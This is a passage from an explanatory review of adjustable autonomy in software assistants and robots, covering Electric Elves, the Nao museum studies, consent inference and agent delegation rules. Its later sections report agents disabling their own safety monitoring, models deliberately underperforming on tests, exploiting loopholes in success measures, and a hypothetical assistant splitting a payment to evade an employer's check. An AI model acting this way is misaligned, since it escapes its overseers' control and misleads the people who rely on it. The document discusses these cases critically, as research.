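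The rewards favoured holding the meeting with the user present, and counted against moving it from its original time, keeping people waiting and interrupting the user. The designers set an infinite penalty for a fourth delay, which ruled out a repeat of the 50 delays. In one resulting plan, Friday first asked the user, then waited, and later delayed the meeting by 15 minutes if the user had still not replied and was somewhere that made a late arrival likely.

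The designers could not know every user's habits, so they let users set safety constraints that forbade or required certain actions. Some users forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required it to ask them in certain circumstances, such as when they were in their office at meeting time and knew they would answer. The algorithm put avoiding forbidden actions first, satisfying requirements second and expected utility last. A constraint therefore applied however much it harmed the team, and a user who forbade all independent action would have left Friday waiting indefinitely, as in the first design.

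Scerri and colleagues tested the effect of these constraints by combining all the users' constraints, ten in total. The combined set removed 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut planning time by 28%. It still left a great many possible strategies, so the constraints could not have replaced the calculation.

### Results from use and from experiments

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000. Over about seven months, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. The group also assigned its research talks by auction, with each Friday bidding on its user's behalf. The system chose the speaker in five of seven auctions, and a person chose in the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

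After the change of method, Friday did not repeat any of the four failures. Its remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. This is good evidence that the new design avoided the old design's worst errors, but it does not show how close the decisions were to the best possible. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that this was hard to judge because user feedback was subjective. The users also included the system's designers, who may have been more patient with it than other people would be.

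The assistants also had drawbacks for users, who felt they had less privacy when Friday tracked them and posted their location. Some began to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. In *Electric Elves*, a later review of what had gone wrong, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) also drew lessons about privacy and social norms in offices. None of the four inputs covers the effort users put into adapting to their own assistants.

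In the model's estimates for a small meeting with the user in the office, acting at once was worth 14.8, asking and then acting 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely −277. For a large meeting in which the user was a passive participant and away from the department, acting at once and asking first were both worth 14.6. When the user's location stayed the same, the strategies Friday chose closely matched the model's predictions, apart from some extra delays at the start.

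The auctions' circumstances changed little from one talk to the next, so the model predicted that one fixed strategy would be enough. The group replaced the decision process for auctions with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then let the agent decide. Based on the records of three auctions, the simple version would have closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% of the available time remaining, compared with 25%, 14% and 29% for the original.

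To see whether complex strategies were useful outside their own office, Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control. When waiting did very little harm, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. When waiting did a lot of harm, it was usually best to give that party a brief chance and then take the decision back. Longer sequences of transfers were most useful when the harm from waiting was moderate.

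Another experiment varied the penalty for delaying a meeting and counted the states in which Friday's plan was to ask the user. The count was highest when the penalty was moderate, so Friday acted less autonomously there than at either extreme. If the penalty is small, a mistaken delay does little harm and Friday can decide alone. If it is very large, Friday clearly should not delay the meeting. In between, the right choice is less clear and the user's judgement is more useful. It would therefore be wrong, in this model, for an agent to ask more often whenever the penalty rises. The result concerns computed plans, and the peak might move or disappear with different rewards.

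### What the calculation leaves to the theory

Scerri and colleagues do not discuss Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory, and list the two only in their references, as editors of a workshop volume. Although the two approaches mostly address different questions, Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, placed Castelfranchi's and Scerri's work together under social autonomy because both define an agent's autonomy in relation to other agents.

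Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Dimensions of adjustable autonomy and mixed-initiative interaction*, separated what an agent is able to do from what it is allowed or obliged to do. Falcone and Castelfranchi had made a similar division between autonomy as self-sufficiency and autonomy as the freedom to decide. A better location sensor would improve Friday's abilities, while a ban on lunchtime meetings would restrict only what it is allowed to do. In the 2001 theory, an agent's ability matters mainly through what the two parties believe about it, whereas the calculation treats ability as part of decision quality and uses it directly to determine who should decide.

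The 2001 theory distinguishes changes of autonomy in Electric Elves by who initiates them. Friday, the delegee, reduces its own autonomy when it asks its user for a decision, and the user, as delegator, reduces it by setting a constraint. In *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents*, Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues (2003) called two formulations of the problem "user-based" and "agent-based" autonomy, which suggests that they too saw a need to separate the parties' roles. An unrequested delay is harder to classify. It may be critical help, but whether Friday has also taken a new freedom depends on whether it was already entitled to delay. The calculation assigns the delay a cost, while the constraints determine whether Friday is entitled to it.

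Falcone and Castelfranchi mainly analyse the delegator's trust in the delegee, whereas Friday also has to estimate how far it can rely on the delegator to answer. The 2001 theory has no equivalent of this estimate, although an agent that asks for help depends on it. Friday's calculation also assumes that a user who answers is right, so Friday could weigh whether to consult a user but had no way to question an answer such as "I'll be on time". Falcone and Castelfranchi's levels of help, by contrast, are based on the possibility that a request is useless or harmful because the delegator is mistaken.

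An agent can use the calculation to decide what to do, and the calculation takes account of harm to other people. These are major advantages, but they depend on having usable figures. Small changes to the weights in Electric Elves made little difference near the values the designers had chosen, but in other ranges they changed Friday's plans greatly. Usable figures are also relatively easy to get for rescheduling meetings, because the same few decisions recur and a team can observe how quickly people reply.

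The model also treats each decision as separate and transfers it whole. Scerri and colleagues left it to later work to consider handing over part of a decision, or acting first and letting the user reverse the action. They also noted that a user who is sent many decisions at once is less likely to reply promptly to any of them. An assistant can therefore ask too many questions even if it correctly calculates the value of each one in isolation.

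## Tests with robots and the arrival of AI agents, 2020 to 2026

From about 2020, Filippo Cantucci, Falcone and colleagues in Rome built robots on the assumption, taken from the levels of help, that a request may leave out something the person wants. Friday, by contrast, treated its user's answers as correct. Each robot questions its user, attributes goals and interests to them, including some they haven't mentioned, and then chooses a level of help. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states a theory of mind. The software follows the belief-desire-intention model, in which a program stores beliefs, considers possible goals and commits to plans for some of them.

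### Learning when to trust a guess

A robot that acts on guesses about its user needs to estimate how accurate those guesses are. In *Investigating Adjustable Social Autonomy in Human Robot Interaction*, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2021) simulated a robot that learned how far to trust its own ability to perceive and model its user as that ability progressively deteriorated. They measured the user's satisfaction with the robot's performance, which the robot was able to keep high despite the deterioration. The journal version, *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, presents the simulation as the first of a series of experiments.

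The 2001 theory explained why an overconfident delegee takes too much autonomy, but not how the delegee could discover its overconfidence. The simulation offers a mechanism for this discovery. However, a simulation's designers decide what satisfies its users, so the result does not show how real people would respond.

### The museum pilot of 2022

Cantucci and Falcone (2022) tested critical help with people in *Autonomous Critical Help by a Robotic Assistant*. Twenty men and six women, aged 25 to 75, visited a virtual museum with the help of Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao asked each visitor which artistic period they liked most, which periods, if any, did not interest them and how much detail they wanted. It also had a model of the museum's curators, which included a rating of each period's importance.

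If the favourite period had the top rating, Nao offered a tour of it, which counted as literal help. Otherwise, Nao looked for a top-rated period in the same broad category, such as modern art. If there was none, it tried a neighbouring category, and as a last resort it chose at random from the periods the visitor had not ruled out. These substitutions counted as critical help, and Nao gave no reasons for them.

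Eleven visitors received literal help and 15 received critical help. They rated their satisfaction with the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for critical help was 3, which was 1.36 points lower than for literal help. Of the 15 who received critical help, four were dissatisfied, four chose the midpoint, six were satisfied and one was very satisfied.

Cantucci and Falcone counted 73.3% of these ratings as positive, but that includes the four at the midpoint. Only seven of the 15 visitors (47%) gave a higher rating. All four dissatisfied visitors must have given the lowest possible score, because an average of 3 puts the total at 45 and the other 11 ratings add up to 41. Visitors were therefore more divided over critical help than the average suggests.

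The comparison is also weak because Nao's rule, rather than chance, determined who received which kind of help. Everyone in the literal group had requested a top-rated period and saw it, while everyone in the critical group had requested a period that the curators rated lower. The two groups may have differed in taste or knowledge of art, and Cantucci and Falcone acknowledge that they measured neither.

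A second museum paper from 2022, *Collaborative Autonomy*, also reports 26 participants. In the published reviews, one reviewer noted that several passages, including the account of the results, closely matched the first paper. According to the reply, the new paper was a revised and enriched extension. The two papers very probably share their data, so they count here as one study. The reply also gives the difference between the groups as 1.13 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.007 from a test suited to such irregularly distributed ratings. A difference this large would be unlikely if the two kinds of help were equally satisfying. However, according to the reply, a sample of 26 could reliably detect only a large effect, of more than one standard deviation.

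### A better tour from a less satisfactory robot

The later museum study, *Redefining User Expectations* (*Electronics*, volume 13, 2024), had a stronger design. The researchers recruited 84 visitors at the Palazzo delle Esposizioni, an exhibition centre in Rome, and gave each two virtual tours, one with literal help and one with critical help, in an order that varied between visitors. Cantucci, Marini and Falcone reported the same study at a workshop, in *Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario*.

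Nao again asked each visitor about their artistic preferences, and this time also about their tolerance for crowds. To give literal help, it chose the most important works from the visitor's preferred period. To give critical help, it could include other periods, and it balanced the importance of the works against how crowded their rooms were. Visual noise over the pictures and background noise over Nao's descriptions simulated the crowds. The table gives the average ratings.

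| What visitors rated | Scale | Literal help | Critical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the quality of the tour | 1 to 5 | 3.17 | 3.52 |
| Satisfaction with the robot's choice | 1 to 5 | 3.82 | 3.48 |
| Surprise at the robot's choices | −5 to 5 | 3.25 | 3.49 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The researchers had expected critical help to score higher on every measure, but it scored lower on satisfaction with the robot. This fits the older account of collaborative conflict, in which a delegator may object to a change even when the result is good.

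The wording of the second question may explain part of the result. Visitors rated their satisfaction with the choice "compared to the artistic habits you expressed at the beginning", which is close to rating whether Nao had followed their request. Literal help has an advantage on such a question. The ratings may therefore show that visitors noticed Nao had departed from their request, rather than that they thought less of the robot.

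The higher tour ratings also call for caution, because the increase was significant only among visitors who received critical help first, although both papers state in their discussions that the order made no difference. Visitors may have found any second tour less appealing, which would increase the advantage of critical help when it came first and cancel it when it came second. There could still be a real benefit on average. The benefit may also have come largely from avoiding simulated noise. Nao could do this without discovering a hidden wish, because visitors had told it how they felt about crowds.

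### Competence and the decision to delegate again

*The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation* (Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, 2025) reports the group's largest study and appeared in a journal in 2026. A market research firm recruited 500 Italian speakers in July 2024, and 373 remained after the researchers excluded people who had answered too fast or failed an attention check. Each participant used a web page to direct the robot Nao in building a tower from four virtual pieces, and watched a video of Nao carrying out each instruction.

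The researchers tested eight versions of the robot by varying three things. The robot either completed the tower or failed. It either moved only the piece requested (literal help) or also moved the next piece (overhelp). It was either friendly and lively or sullen, with remarks such as "It's boring moving the pieces". Participants then rated their cognitive trust, meaning their judgement of the robot's abilities and reliability, and their affective trust, which concerned qualities such as friendliness. They also said whether they would delegate a new task to the robot.

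Competence raised cognitive trust, affective trust and the willingness to delegate. Personality affected only affective trust. Autonomy changed how competence affected cognitive trust and how personality affected affective trust. Cognitive trust predicted willingness to delegate, but affective trust had no significant effect on it.

Most of this agrees with Castelfranchi and Falcone's view that people delegate based on their beliefs about what a delegee can and will do. The result for personality fits less well. The sullen robot talked as if it did not want to help, which should have made participants less sure that it would act, and so less willing to delegate to it. It did not, probably because they saw the robot obey despite its complaints. The experiment could not separate reluctance from unreliability, because the sullen robot never refused.

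In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2026) also found that perceived autonomy had a limited effect on trust, using a different humanoid robot, Pepper. Making Pepper seem more autonomous changed how sincere people thought it was, but had no significant effect on other aspects of trust. People's existing attitudes towards robots were associated with how much they trusted it.

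### What small samples and easy tasks leave untested

A disappointing museum tour wastes only a few minutes of a visitor's time, and a failed virtual tower does no harm. People might be much less willing to accept an unrequested change to a medical appointment or a payment, or they might value it more if it prevented serious harm. None of these studies tested hyper-critical help, in which the helper sets the request aside altogether.

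The studies with people also compared fixed levels of help and did not examine how autonomy is adjusted during a relationship. A museum visitor could not object to the proposed tour before it started, restrict what Nao might change next time or give it more freedom after a success. The question about delegating a new task comes closest to examining such adjustment, but the answers do not show which decisions people would leave to the robot. Meta-autonomy and the delegator's gradual adjustments, both central to the 2001 theory, therefore remain untested. The shared expectations on which entitlement depends also could not develop in one short meeting.

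### Permission to act on an inferred goal

Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, raises an objection to the group's robots that larger samples would not answer. He questions whether a person has consented when a robot infers what they want and acts without being asked, which he calls the consent inference problem. If the robot's authority rests on consent it inferred but nobody gave, he calls that consent fabricated. He also sees a risk in the finding about competence, since people may hand authority to a capable robot without considering what they have agreed to.

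The problem can grow when robots delegate to one another. In one of Haklidir's scenarios, a resident tells a household robot to keep the house tidy. It asks a second robot to clean the kitchen, and the second arranges for a third to throw away expired items. Each robot's reading of the instruction may be reasonable, but the resident never agreed to have their belongings thrown away. Haklidir proposes that the system should stop and ask for explicit consent before any such irreversible action.

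The theory implies that a helper may depart from a request only if it is entitled to. In *A Cognitive Approach to Model Intelligent Collaboration in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Cantucci and Falcone say that people must accept a robot's role and its prerogatives, and that they may refuse help if they think the robot has no right to offer it. People may also misunderstand the robot's behaviour, or doubt that it is acting for their benefit rather than someone else's. The paper's main remedy is for the robot to explain its reasons.

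This reply only partly succeeds. Entitlement depends on shared knowledge of what the delegator has accepted. A robot's private model of a person cannot create that knowledge, however accurate it is, so by the theory's own definition, inferring a goal does not give the robot permission to act on it. An explanation can help the robot obtain permission if it comes before the action, but afterwards it can only give reasons for what the robot has done. Cantucci and Falcone weaken their position further by saying that a robot could start such help without negotiation or agreement.

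In the 2022 pilot, for example, visitors knew that Nao would choose their tour, but nobody had warned them that it might replace the period they asked for. Whether they had entitled it to do so depends on how one reads "choose". Asking visitors before the tour whether Nao could make that change would have settled the matter.

Emergencies are the hardest case for a strict consent rule. If a robot detects a dangerous heart rhythm and the person cannot answer, waiting for permission could be fatal. Haklidir notes that emergency medicine relies on presumed consent, but this exception has its own justification and doesn't extend to a robot that changes a museum tour. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) proposes a standing mandate, which the person can revoke, as a more general basis for unrequested help. Ferreira, who cites Castelfranchi and Falcone's 1998 paper on delegation,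 treats an agent's estimates of a person's condition as fallible and open to that person's correction. The agent's permission to help comes from the mandate, and its estimates only help it decide how to use that permission.

### Helping within the rules

AI agents built on language models now carry out long tasks with tools such as web browsers and payment systems, so they often have to choose another method when the first fails. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that limits this choice. According to THE Journal's article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027.

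The draft rule and critical help conflict only in some cases. If the 8:00 train is full and the traveller allows alternatives, an assistant can book the 7:30 without breaking any rule. But suppose the only seats left are in first class, which the traveller's employer does not pay for. An assistant that splits the fare into two smaller payments to avoid the employer's check still gets the traveller to the meeting by another plan. This fits the definition of critical help, but the draft forbids it.

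The original theory cannot distinguish the two bookings by their form, because it defines a task as an action and a result and does not cover rules set by third parties. Cantucci and Falcone (2023) partly fill this gap by adding constraints to plans. For instance, before their robot opens a window for an overheated visitor, it should check whether the museum allows this, whether it would disturb others and whether a child could fall out. But they also let the robot question social rules in light of a particular user's needs, which gives it more room for judgement than Microsoft's draft appears to allow.

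For agents that can spend money or change records, the draft's approach is safer, since a confident agent may be wrong about why a rule exists. However, some tasks will fail because of rules that nobody meant to apply to them. Meta-autonomy offers a way to reduce these failures. The assistant can obey the rule by leaving the first-class seat unbooked, then report the problem and ask the employer for an exception.

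### Excessive help or the agent's own aims

In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. An agent might do this because it interprets a request too broadly or because it has aims that monitoring would obstruct. Falcone and Castelfranchi left out the second possibility when they excluded the delegee's own goals, so their levels of help cannot be used to decide between the two explanations.

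Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition of adoption suggests a test of whether an agent is only trying to help, because an adopted goal lasts only as long as the delegator has it. If the delegator cancels the task, or makes clear that monitoring matters more, a helpful agent should stop, and one that continues may have another aim. The test can mislead, because an agent with its own aims may comply while it expects to be watched, and a helpful agent may misunderstand the correction.

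In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that most current agents probably have no hidden agenda, although they cite controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. They point out that an agent can also do harm because its designers specified its objective badly, or because it has learned to exploit a loophole in how they measure success. Such an agent may be trying neither to help its user nor to pursue a plan of its own, and the theory has no category for this third possibility.

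The theory is more useful for deciding whether the agent overstepped. It treats openness and control as separate components of autonomy, so permission to choose a method does not include permission to remove the delegator's checks. A delegator can therefore object to weakened monitoring without first establishing the agent's motive. This matters because the monitoring may be the delegator's best evidence of what the agent is trying to do.

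### Delegation with explicit limits

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose to write an agent's permissions down in advance as a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that it may take without asking. For an action a to fall within the envelope, four conditions must hold:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

Here A is the set of available actions. Condition σ requires the action to fit the meaning of the request, ε requires it to rest on acceptable evidence, π requires it to follow a permitted procedure, and ι requires the agent to have the authority to take it. The agent acts when the action is inside the envelope, asks when it is at the boundary, and must refer the decision to someone else or do nothing when it is outside.

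The main example is an AI travel agent that rebooks an employee's flight after a meeting has moved. It may use only the current company policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old. It can act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It must get approval for an international trip or a larger fare increase.

Since an agent is often unsure whether the conditions hold, Armesto and Kolb also define a version based on probability. The agent may act if the probability that all four conditions hold reaches a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. Suppose, with invented figures, that reserving a seat requires 90% confidence and buying it requires 99%. An agent that is 95% confident may reserve the seat but must ask before buying it. The agent also needs limits on sequences of actions, because steps that are harmless separately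 may be forbidden together. For example, a company may let an employee draft payments and approve payments, but not approve a payment they drafted.

Armesto and Kolb do not cite Falcone and Castelfranchi, although the envelope addresses the same problem as entitlement. The envelope replaces an understanding between two parties with explicit conditions that others can inspect, and it keeps some of the benefits of open delegation because it limits the plan without specifying it. But the proposal has no experimental results yet, and the probabilistic version relies on the agent's estimate of its own reliability. An overconfident agent would still act when it should ask, which is the problem that the Rome group's simulation addressed.

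Written limits also cannot cover every unsuitable request. Tomašev and colleagues, who cite Falcone and Castelfranchi's work on delegation and levels of autonomy, want agents to challenge a permitted instruction when its context makes it doubtful. They also want contracts to allow renegotiation after unforeseen events. Both proposals resemble meta-autonomy. However, Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models may be unlikely to challenge anyone, because training has made them too inclined to agree and follow instructions.
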